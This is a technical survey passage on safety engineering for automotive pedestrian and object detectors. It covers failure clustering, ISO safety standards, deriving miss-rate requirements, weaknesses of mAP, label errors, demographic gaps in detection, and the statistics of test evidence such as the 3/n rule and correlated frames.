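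Irrelevant features also do harm. Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data and their Domain-Knowledge-Guided Clustering*, tested for this without needing a known correct grouping. They took 50 lane-change scenarios and added to each a distant car that had no influence on the main vehicle. A sensible grouping should put the altered scenario in the same group as the original. Their network did so in only 7% of cases, and k-means applied to the network's compressed data did so in 9%. After they trained the network to also predict the type of manoeuvre and how strongly each neighbouring car influenced it, the figures rose to 57% for the network and 18% for k-means.

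Even after that improvement, an irrelevant car moved more than four in ten scenarios to a different group. The check is still worth copying, since anyone can make a change that should not matter and count how often the group changes. But a program that put everything in one group would pass perfectly, so the team also measured whether each group contained a single type of manoeuvre.

Expert rules did better than clustering at an earlier step, detecting when a scenario begins. People marked 119 changes of behaviour by 100 vehicles. Simple rules on acceleration and sideways movement found 109, with 38 false alarms, while a clustering network found 86, with 199 false alarms. Motorway driving is regular enough for rules to describe, and a developer who can write a rule usually gains nothing by using a program to discover it.

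### Grouping the images on which a network fails

After a test, engineers may have thousands of images on which a network gave a wrong answer. They need to know whether the errors share causes, since a cause such as "the driver's pupil is barely visible" points to new training data or an additional sensor. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) groups the images by which parts of the network most influenced the wrong answer. An engineer looks at each group for something the images have in common. In a test on a gaze detector, the images in one group had received several different wrong answers, all because the network had not learned to recognise an eye looking straight ahead.

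*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 ways of doing this. Each turned images into numerical features, in some cases reduced the number of features, and then applied k-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN that adapts the radius to each group. The study tested them on six networks from the car industry. Four used synthetic images of people in the car to judge gaze, drowsiness, head position and whether someone had left a child unattended. The other two used real road images to predict the steering angle and the positions of other cars.

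The team planted the causes themselves so that they would know the correct grouping. They took images that a network had handled correctly and spoiled them in one of nine ways, for example by darkening or blurring them, adding noise, or drawing a mask over the driver's face. Not every cause suited every network, so this gave 29 combinations of network and cause. They then measured purity, the largest share of a group that comes from one planted cause. They counted a cause as covered if it made up at least 90% of one or more groups.

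The best methods extracted features with a ready-made network trained on general photographs. UMAP then reduced the features to two while keeping similar images close together, and DBSCAN formed the groups. The table compares three of these methods with a k-means method that also did well on purity. The column for rare causes comes from a further experiment with 60 sets of images in which the causes varied in frequency. A cause counted as rare if it accounted for less than 18% of the images.

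| Feature network and method | Average purity | Causes covered | Rare causes covered | Groups to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 of 29 | 85% | 174 |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 of 29 | 71% | 179 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 of 29 | 82% | 161 |
| VGG-16, k-means | 93.2% | 17 of 29 | 51% | 19 |

K-means makes only about one group for each cause it finds, so engineers have far less to review, but it misses many of the causes. Attaoui and colleagues therefore recommend the first method in the table, which makes about six groups for each cause it finds. Reviewing the extra groups wastes a little time, but a cause that never gets its own group may go unnoticed until the car is on the road. No method did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failures, and in a mature system the dangerous causes may well be that rare.

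Two results are counterintuitive. Training the feature network further on images from the same task made the groups worse, probably because the network lost general features that would have revealed the planted faults. Grouping images by what influenced the failing network also produced worse groups overall. Darkness or noise affects every pixel, but its effect inside the network differs from image to image, so images with the same fault end up in different groups.

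The team estimates that the recommended method saves 91% of the inspection work, assuming an engineer can view a whole group as an animation as quickly as one image. Their earlier user study found that five images per group are enough to identify the cause. An engineer who viewed five images from each of the 174 groups would inspect 870 of the 1,990 images, a saving of 56%.

Planted faults show that a method can recover known causes, and most of these were easy to see. The road networks received only noise, blur, darkness and wrongly scaled images, not harder cases such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van. The team also counted the car-position network as failing only when it reported a car in the wrong place, so an image on which it missed a car would not have entered the analysis. They could check groups of genuine failures on only three of the cabin networks, where the simulator's settings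 suggested likely causes. The recommended method covered all of those causes, with a purity of 87%, but under a looser rule that counted a cause as covered if it was the most common one in a group.

Without planted causes, engineers often use an internal score such as the silhouette index, which Attaoui and colleagues used to tune DBSCAN's MinPts. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so it approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart. A high score only means that the groups are distinct in the chosen features. If those features mostly reflect the colour of the car seats, grouping the images by seat colour will score well.

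A better check is to use the engineer's explanation to predict failures on new images. If a group suggests that low light causes the failures, the team can collect new low-light images and brighter ones that are otherwise the same, then compare the failure rates. An explanation that passes this test is useful even if another method would have produced different groups. The procedure still depends on the failures that happened to occur in the original test, and finding others requires a deliberate search.

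## Setting safety requirements for a learned detector

Engineers need to know what a detector must achieve before they can sort its failures. The car industry has an established method for writing such requirements, which works well for software that people write as rules but less well for software that has learned its task from examples.

### Why "detect every pedestrian" is not a specification

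Developers following ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, should specify what each unit of software must do and then check the unit against that specification. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, lists the standard's methods for deriving the tests. Engineers analyse the requirements, divide the possible inputs into classes that the software should treat alike, test values at the boundaries between classes, and use their experience to guess where errors are likely.

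This works well for a unit that calculates stopping distance from speed. The specification is a formula, so a tester can work out the right answer for any input. The classes are valid and invalid speeds, and the boundaries are zero and the car's top speed.

No formula defines a pedestrian in an image, and the boundaries of the category are hard to state. A figure on a poster is not a pedestrian, but someone whose legs show below an open van door is, and people disagree about a person on a skateboard. People can usually judge one image at a time, so engineers can recognise a detector's errors after they occur, but they cannot list every possible input in advance.

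No detector finds every pedestrian, so all candidates would fail a requirement to do so, and engineers couldn't use it to choose between them. A usable requirement has to state how often the detector may miss a pedestrian, at what distance and in which conditions.

### What the three standards cover

ISO, the international standards organisation, divides hazards between two standards according to their cause. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Examples of such malfunctions are a loose camera cable and a memory error that corrupts one of a network's weights. The standard assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended.

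That assumption fails for perception, because a detector can miss a pedestrian even when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this case. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by shortfalls in the system's specification or abilities. ISO (2022) gives uncommon road signs as an example of a specification shortfall, because the car cannot handle them properly if nobody included them in the specification. A sensor with too short a range is an example of a shortfall in ability.

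A triggering condition is a specific circumstance that brings out such a shortfall and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the shortfall is the inaccurate perception.

For example, low sun behind a pedestrian could be the triggering condition. It exposes the detector's weakness with low contrast, and the detector reports nothing. The car then fails to brake, which is the hazardous behaviour, and harm follows if the pedestrian is in its path and nobody intervenes. If the lidar would have detected the pedestrian anyway, the camera's weakness is dangerous only in combination with a weakness in the lidar. ISO treats the two cases separately, and the distinction affects how strict the camera's requirement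 must be. Engineers can rely on a second sensor to relax that requirement only for conditions that do not weaken both sensors, which excludes fog.

The third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. It has a clause on deriving safety requirements for AI systems and an annex on gaps in ISO 26262 when it is applied to machine learning. ISO can publish a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) with less agreement among its members than a full International Standard requires.

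| Document | Source of the hazard | Example with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics or software | The camera's processor stops, so the detector gets no images |
| ISO 21448 | A specification or ability that falls short, with nothing broken | Low sun hides the pedestrian from a working detector |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Either of these, where the system uses AI | The training data held too few people at dusk |

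ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a permitted miss rate. ISO explains that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Each project must instead build its own argument that the AI is safe enough. UL 4600, the American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, takes the same approach.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets rules for how developers derive their requirements. According to Hawkins, they must define the inputs the system has to handle, both as driving conditions (the ODD) and as data formats such as image size. They must trace each refined requirement to a vehicle-level safety requirement, an assumption or critical scenario, or a possible cause of error such as a triggering condition. If the system meets a requirement in only part of its input range, they must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle,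 which can then restrict the ODD or add another safeguard.

### Where the revision stands

The 2024 text of ISO/PAS 8800 is still in force, but ISO has begun to replace it. On 10 February 2026 ISO moved its catalogue entry to stage 90.92, "to be revised". ISO first planned a two-part revision that would have remained a PAS, but it dropped that plan and on 7 October 2026 registered two projects for a full International Standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will contain the definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) the general requirements. Both are at stage 20.00, the start of drafting.

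The new Part 2 is to apply to any AI technology, and later parts will refine it for particular methods such as machine learning. The 2024 text it replaces concentrates on machine learning, although ISO notes that it does not cover deep neural networks in detail. A team working on a detector may therefore find the new Part 2 less directly useful than the 2024 text, at least until the later parts appear. DIN, the German standards body, lists two technical reports begun in June 2026 that may fill some of the gap, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026).

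The two older standards are also being revised. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026) is a working draft of the next ISO 21448. For ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. Its scope still excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has failed, so the next edition will not specify a miss rate for pedestrians either.

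### From braking distance to a requirement

With no figure to copy from a standard, developers have to work one out from the vehicle. Take a car at 50 km/h, which is 13.9 metres per second. Suppose that 0.5 seconds pass between the camera image and the start of braking, and that the car then slows at 6 m/s². With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres.

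If the pedestrian is visible from 40 metres, the car can travel 17 metres before it must begin to react. That takes about 1.2 seconds, so a detector that processes 10 images a second has 12 images in which to detect the pedestrian.

The number of frames in which the detector can find the pedestrian depends heavily on the assumptions. If a parked van hides the pedestrian until the car is 25 metres away, the detector has only one frame. Low road grip can have the same effect. For their calculation at 30 km/h, Feifel and colleagues assumed a slippery surface, which corresponds to braking at about 2.9 m/s². At 50 km/h, the same grip gives a stopping distance of nearly 40 metres, and the detector must again succeed in the first frame. A requirement based on 12 frames therefore needs to include its assumptions about speed, grip and visibility.

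Suppose that two detectors each miss a visible pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the first detector's misses are independent of each other, its chance of missing the pedestrian in all 12 frames is 0.1¹², or one in a trillion. If the second detector sees a given pedestrian either in every frame or in none, its chance of missing all 12 is one in ten.

Real detectors lie somewhere in between. One simple model assumes that after a missed frame the detector has some fixed chance of missing the next one too, while the overall miss rate stays at 10%:

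| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of missing all 12 frames |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 32 |
| 100% (always together) | 1 in 10 |

### Why misses come in runs

Successive frames are a tenth of a second apart, so whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame usually hides them in the next. *TRIM* (2026) attributes missed objects to sparse sensor returns, bad weather and complicated occlusion, all of which are likely to last longer than a second.

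*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows how a tracker can go wrong by treating a detector's misses as independent. In one lidar recording, a detector that had followed a car for some time lost it for three frames, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. The detector then found the car again. If a tracker put the probability that the car was there at 99.9% before the misses, and assumed that a detector misses a real object 5% of the time, treating the three misses as independent would lower the probability to 11%. Allowing for misses that persist would keep it at 87.5%, though this figure depends on an assumption about how quickly such lapses end. Motro and Ghosh also built persistence into a tracker, which performed notably better with all three detectors they tried on real driving data.

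A tracker can bridge a run of misses only for an object that the detector has already found. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case where a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops a known object after nine consecutive misses, and by a physical calculation, five more misses lead to a crash. In this case, the detector's requirement concerns runs of misses inside the region that matters for the car's path, since scattered misses do no harm. A pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van has no track yet, so the tracker cannot bridge any misses.

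### A worked example with stop signs

Hawkins's example starts from the whole vehicle, in line with ISO/PAS 8800. A vehicle-level safety analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. To turn that chance into requirements for the detector, engineers consider the frame rate, how the car combines detections, its speed and its braking in poor road conditions. For example, the detector must correctly detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. It must also place them within 1.2 metres of their true position.

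The weak point is the step from a per-sign requirement to a per-frame one. Suppose the car meets 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one. A detector that detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never detects the other will meet the 95% per-frame requirement, yet it will miss 25 of the 500 signs. The per-frame requirement is enough only if misses in different frames of the same sign are close to independent, and the example does not show that they are.

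The requirement on false detections is that, where no stop sign exists, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This is ambiguous enough that two test teams could disagree on whether the same detector passes. The requirement probably means that at least 99% of frames without a stop sign must be free of false detections. At 10 frames a second, that would still permit 360 false detections an hour, so the rest of the system would have to filter out nearly all of them. It could also mean that the detector must never report a nonexistent sign with more than 99% confidence, which is a much weaker demand.

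Hawkins then translates the requirements into one that engineers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must reach this score over set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and sign obstruction and damage. Multiplying the levels in Hawkins's list gives 1,728 combinations, and under a further requirement the data must cover each viable one. The example dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or about 1,200 per type, so real images could not cover all the combinations for every type, even if spread evenly. The dataset also had too few images of heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones.

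### What mean average precision leaves out

Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard benchmark score for detectors. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is one minus the miss rate. Changing the confidence threshold trades one against the other. Average precision summarises that trade-off for one class by averaging precision over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, counting precision as zero at any level the detector never reaches. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes.

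If a test set contains 100 pedestrians and a detector finds 90 of them with no false detections, its average precision is 0.90 whichever ten it missed. Those ten could be on a distant pavement or closest to the car's front bumper. They could also be ten people each missed briefly, or one person missed for a whole second.

Averaging over classes can hide a decline in one class as well. In a benchmark with ten classes, the average precision for pedestrians could fall from 0.90 to 0.70 while the other nine classes each gained 0.03, and the mAP would rise slightly. The mAP also combines results from every confidence threshold, whereas a car typically runs with one.

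Hawkins recognizes the difficulty and insists that developers justify why the chosen mAP satisfies the original safety requirements. For position, they would have to show that any box inaccurate enough to violate the distance limit also counts against the mAP. No similar argument works for consecutive misses, because mAP does not depend on the order of the frames.

### Scores that weight errors by danger

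Several groups have proposed scores that account for where an error occurs. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a truck ahead and two reported boxes that the usual measures rate equally because they have the same overlap and position error. One box lies too far away and leaves the near end of the truck uncovered, so the planner overestimates the room ahead.

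Their measure, USC, checks each reported box that matches a real object in two ways. Seen from the car, the box should cover the whole object, and its nearest parts should be no farther away than the object's nearest parts. A box that satisfies both gets the maximum score. A huge box placed much too close would also score well, although it would make the car brake unnecessarily. A missed pedestrian would not affect USC, because there would be no matching box to check. They therefore average USC with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size and other properties.

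To see whether this helps, they compared several scores with the rate of collisions in closed-loop simulation, where the car's own actions change what it sees next. A correlation of 1 would mean that collisions follow the score perfectly:

| Score | Correlation with simulated collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| USC, averaged over classes | 0.814 |
| NDS and USC combined | 0.925 |

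Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which is about half for mAP and 86% for the combined score. A developer comparing a poor detector with a good one will therefore usually be right to prefer the one with the higher mAP, but mAP is less useful for choosing between two good detectors. The result comes from simulation and from the inventors of the combined score, so others need to repeat it.

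Liao and colleagues also use the idea in training. They modify the usual overlap measure so that the parts of an object nearest the self-driving car count for more. For another car whose centre is 10 metres away, the simplest version of the formula gives a point at 8 metres a weight of 10/8, or 1.25, and a point at 12 metres a weight of 0.83. Training SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, with this measure cut its collision rate by nearly 30%.

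*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) comes closer to the braking example. Its metric uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of safe-distance rules, to mark out the zones in which an object could be involved in a collision. It penalises undetected objects in those zones and takes into account how long detection took. A detector that first reports a pedestrian in the thirteenth frame can therefore score worse than one that does so in the second, even if their miss rates are similar.

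*EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because an error in detecting the lane can change which objects are dangerous. It combines the two results with a power mean, a type of average that can give the worse result more influence. For scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.6, but the harmonic mean, a type of power mean, is 0.45. The papers on both metrics warn that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

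A weighted score is still an average over a test set, so it is better for comparing detectors than for accepting one. An acceptance requirement is easier to defend if it counts encounters, such as "Of pedestrians who are in the car's path and visible for at least 1.2 seconds before the last moment to brake, the detector shall report all but one in N in time." N would come from the vehicle's risk target, and the requirement would have to hold separately at night, in rain and in every other condition known to cause misses. Checking the requirement takes a lot of data, because 12 frames of one pedestrian count as a single trial.

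### How requirements go out of date

Even a well-written requirement can become outdated when the system changes. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) studied this problem in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. They borrow the idea of debt from software engineering, where a shortcut today means extra work later. Requirements debt is the accumulation of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements.

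They interviewed 16 people online between March and June 2025, for about an hour each. Thirteen worked in industry, among them engineers, architects and a chief executive, and three were researchers. The paper reports 13 companies, but its list of interviewees names 11. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). More than 800 passages were grouped into five themes.

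The interviewees said requirements kept changing as models, sensors and regulations changed. From their accounts, Saeeda and Abraham identified several kinds of debt. Semantic drift occurs when a retrained model no longer does what the documents describe. A validation backlog builds up when new versions arrive faster than anyone can test them. Calibration debt arises when a team upgrades a sensor but postpones readjusting the software that combines the sensors' data. Rules that differ between countries add more work, and an engineering manager said safety tests that used to be common to Europe are now "fine-tuned for each and every country".

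The braking example shows how one of these debts, which they call timing debt, could arise. Suppose the team replaces the detector with a more accurate but slower one, and the delay before braking grows from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. At 50 km/h the car travels another 2.8 metres in the extra 0.2 seconds, so the detector has 10 frames instead of 12. If nobody updates the requirement, the new detector can pass a test that no longer corresponds to a safe stop, and its better accuracy may make the mistake harder to notice.

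Two of the interviewees had different ideas of acceptable performance. A machine-learning engineer would allow a new version to get worse at something if "it is justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". A solution architect described calculating accuracy in each scenario and taking the worst. The engineer's rule is reasonable if the team has agreed which losses are never acceptable. Otherwise, a team could accept worse detection of pedestrians at night in exchange for better detection of cars by day, a trade that averaging over classes also allows.

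Saeeda and Abraham recommend a debt register, a running list of the tests to repeat and the compliance gaps to close. They also want developers to link each requirement to specific versions of the data and the model, and to update the safety argument whenever they retrain. These recommendations are sensible, but the study did not test them. It also did not measure how much debt any company had or whether debt had led to missed detections. The interview questions were about changing requirements, and the researchers arrived at the idea of debt while analysing the answers. The sample is small and drawn mostly from the Swedish car industry, so the study is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

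## How much evidence test data and test miles give

A requirement to detect all but one in N pedestrians in time is only useful if developers can test whether a detector meets it. How much evidence such a test gives depends on how closely the test data resemble real driving conditions, how accurate the labels are and how many independent trials the data contain.

### Choosing the test conditions

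A team first has to divide the ODD into conditions such as day, night, rain and fog, and decide how much of each to record. If it copies the proportions of ordinary driving, it will record very little of the rare ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight ready-made pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four public datasets. When they sorted the images by weather, they found 277 with rain, 3,800 without, and too few with fog or snow to analyse.

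Recording extra rain and night driving solves this problem, but the average over the test set then no longer matches the miss rate on the road. The eight detectors missed on average 18.8% of adults by day and 37.7% at night. A test set with equal numbers of adults by day and at night would give a miss rate of 28.3%, but a car that meets a tenth of its pedestrians at night would miss 20.7%. Developers therefore need to report each condition separately and weight any overall figure by the share of pedestrians they expect in each condition on the road.

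Recording more data in the same easy conditions adds little evidence. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) argues that test miles quickly lose value when most of them come from the same quiet highways.

### Keeping test drives apart from training drives

Test scores are too high if the test contains information from the training data that the car will not have on the road. Engineers call this leakage. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports advice to separate test and training data by place, time and feature. Shuffling video frames at random before dividing them causes the most leakage, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Dividing the data by drive causes less, but two drives can still pass the same spot.

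Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured how testing models in the same places where they were trained affects results on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a model's planned path in recorded scenes. In the original split, 89.6% of the test scenes lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They split the data again by area, which cut the overlap to 0.2%, and trained the same models on each split. They then compared the results on 7,941 scenes that neither version of a model had seen in training.

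The three models that used sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower (out of 100) when trained on the separated data. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points. The model with the largest drop lost 6.9 points at places where an original training drive had passed in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. It failed completely in 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%.

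In an earlier experiment, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in one model's score on a test that included artificially re-rendered scenes. But when Poh and colleagues held out Pittsburgh and tested two other models on recorded scenes, both lost about 11 points there and less than one point in other cities. Poh and colleagues did not test whether the effect also appears on re-rendered scenes, so both results may be right.

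Models that map the road from sensor data depend even more on familiar places. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that using different places for training and testing cut their mean average precision by more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2, another driving dataset.

Road layouts stay the same between drives but pedestrians move, so a pedestrian detector probably gains less from having seen a place before than a model that predicts road layout. It could still learn that a particular statue or poster is not a person, which would make its false detections look rarer than they will be in a new city. Testing on the training streets is realistic for a robotaxi that will only serve those streets, but the results give little evidence of how it would perform in another city.

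### Errors in the labels

Test scores also depend on labels that people drew, and people miss objects. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), experts checked samples of images from well-known datasets for visible objects without a label. They found that labels were missing for 41.5% of the objects in KITTI, a German driving dataset, and 11.1% of those in Cityscapes.

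The KITTI figure overstates the problem because it includes objects in "don't care" regions, which the dataset's makers deliberately left unlabelled. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the annotators clearly agreed on, the missing objects equalled 2.4% of the original number of labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. For pedestrians alone, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) counts 384 label errors in 1,497 KITTI images, or about one error for every four images.

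Missing labels can make a detector look safer than it is. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 900 of them labelled, and the detector finds 855 of those 900. Its measured miss rate is 5%. The 100 unlabelled pedestrians are mostly small or half hidden, so the detector finds only 50 of them. The true miss rate is 95 in 1,000, or 9.5%. The test also counts the 50 correct detections of unlabelled pedestrians as false positives.

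Penquitt and colleagues drew new labels and found that these could change detectors' scores sharply. The mean average precision of YOLOv8-L, a common detector, rose from 38.1 to 44.4 on Cityscapes and fell from 74.7 to 26.7 on KITTI. The detector that ranked fourth of six on KITTI's old labels ranked first on the new ones, although Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable.

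Software is not yet good at finding these errors. The best method in the study took a detector's boxes that matched no label and sorted them by confidence score. At its best setting on Cityscapes, it found 44% of the label errors, and 72% of the boxes it flagged were not errors. People therefore still have to review the labels, and if they review only the images where the detector and the labels disagree, they will never find a pedestrian that both missed. Lidar data, or later frames in which the pedestrian is closer, may reveal some of these pedestrians. Even the new labels lacked 3.8% of the visible objects in Cityscapes, so without further checks they cannot show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000.

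### Children, wheelchair users and other small groups

A detector can perform well on average and still detect a small group poorly. Li and colleagues checked for this by labelling the apparent age and sex of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. Although these pedestrians were relatively easy to detect, all eight detectors missed children more often than adults. The table gives the average miss rates and those of Cascade R-CNN, one of the two most accurate detectors in the comparison.

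| Detector | Adults, day | Children, day | Adults, night | Children, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight | 18.8% | 41.3% | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5% | 25.6% | 6.8% | 33.8% |

Cascade R-CNN missed far fewer people than the average detector, but by day it missed children nearly six times as often as adults. A developer who chose it for its overall miss rate would still have a large gap between children and adults to close.

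The eight detectors missed men and women about equally by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. Li and colleagues found no significant average difference in miss rates by skin tone. The detectors are several years old and nobody adapted them to a particular car, so commercial systems should miss fewer people in every group.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children take up fewer pixels. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* examines a similar question for posture by checking whether differences between groups remain among pedestrians of equal height in the image. Comparing pedestrians at equal height helps to find the cause, but comparing them at equal distance is what matters for safety, because the car needs the same distance to stop for a child as for an adult.

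Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label were children, and only 68 of those came from the main night-time dataset. The night percentages are consistent with a total of 71 children, of whom Cascade R-CNN missed 24. If these 71 are treated as independent trials, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 24% to 45%. This estimate is precise enough to show a gap in miss rate between children and adults, but far too imprecise to show that a future detector has closed it.

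Most public driving datasets do not allow this calculation for wheelchair users. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) note in *PMMA* that KITTI, nuScenes, Cityscapes and the Waymo Open Dataset do not distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) names only one public dataset with labels for children, elderly people and wheelchair users.

Liu and colleagues made a dataset of more than 28,000 labelled images. The images come from three recordings made on one day in one car park, where graduate students used three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The training and test images therefore show the same car park, and 799 of the test images come from a recording that also supplied 13,248 training images. The dataset is useful for training a detector to recognise wheelchairs, but it cannot show how often a car would miss wheelchair users at night in a city.

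A test report should give the number of people tested next to every miss rate. Teams also need to decide before the test which groups to report and how many people each group needs, or they may report only the groups on which the system did well.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it misses none of n pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

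(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n.

If the true miss rate were above 3/n, a test on n cases would have no misses less than 5% of the time. A test with no misses therefore bounds the miss rate at 3/n with 95% confidence. Detecting all 71 children at night would have given a bound of about 4%. To show a miss rate below one in 1,000, the team would need 3,000 children and no misses.

Each miss raises the bound, to about 4.7/n with one miss and 6.3/n with two. A team that planned for 3,000 children and then saw one miss would need about 4,700 in total to support the same claim.

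A detector that meets the requirement can also easily fail under this rule. If its true miss rate is exactly the permitted one, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3/p trials without a miss. Its miss rate must be 4.3 times lower than permitted for an even chance of passing, and about 28 times lower for a 90% chance. Developers therefore usually need a larger test that allows a few misses.

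### Why 10,000 frames are not 10,000 trials

At 10 frames a second, a car records 10,000 frames in about 17 minutes. These frames share the same weather, light, camera and streets, and many show the same people, so the detector's results on them are correlated. The 3/n rule assumes independent results, so a run with no mistakes does not show that the miss rate is below 0.03%.

If every pair of frames has the same correlation ρ (0 for unrelated results, 1 for identical ones), the effective number of independent trials is

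n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is a standard result from survey statistics, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper on repeated sampling from AI models, gives a short proof. For 10,000 frames without a miss, it gives the following approximate bounds:

| Correlation between any two frames | Effective trials | Bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.001 | 909 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 3% |
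| 0.1 | 10 | 26% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, removes 99% of the apparent evidence. Recording the same streets for longer does not help much, because at that correlation the effective number of trials can never exceed 100.

Other correlations fade over time. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), a paper on software that estimates a vehicle's motion, gives an example of 1,000 laser scans in which the errors of neighbouring scans have a correlation of 0.99. Treating the scans as independent gives an interval of ±0.06 cm for the average error, but the correct interval is ±0.83 cm, about 13 times wider. By the same calculation, 10,000 frames would amount to roughly 50 independent ones.

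The usual remedy is to resample the data in large pieces. Poh and colleagues, for example, resampled whole drives 2,000 times and used the spread of the scores as their measure of uncertainty. This fails when the detector has made no mistakes, because every resample also contains none and the interval shrinks to zero. The team then has to count separate encounters, ideally with different people in different places, and apply the 3/n rule to that count.

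### From frames to fatal crashes

The same rule applies to whole cars, with a mile as the trial and a death as the failure. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, used the 2013 rate for American drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a single death. They also calculated the distances for injuries and crashes, and for two more demanding questions:

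| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, and no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

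Tests must be longer on safer roads, because human drivers have fewer crashes there. German motorways have had about one fatal crash per 662 million km, and one estimate puts the test distance for showing an improvement at ten times that, 6.62 billion km. Over this distance, a car as safe as a human driver would have ten fatal crashes on average, and a car twice as safe would have five. The chance of five or fewer is about 62% for the safer car and about 7% for the other, so even a test this long has a fair chance of failing to show that the safer car is an improvement.

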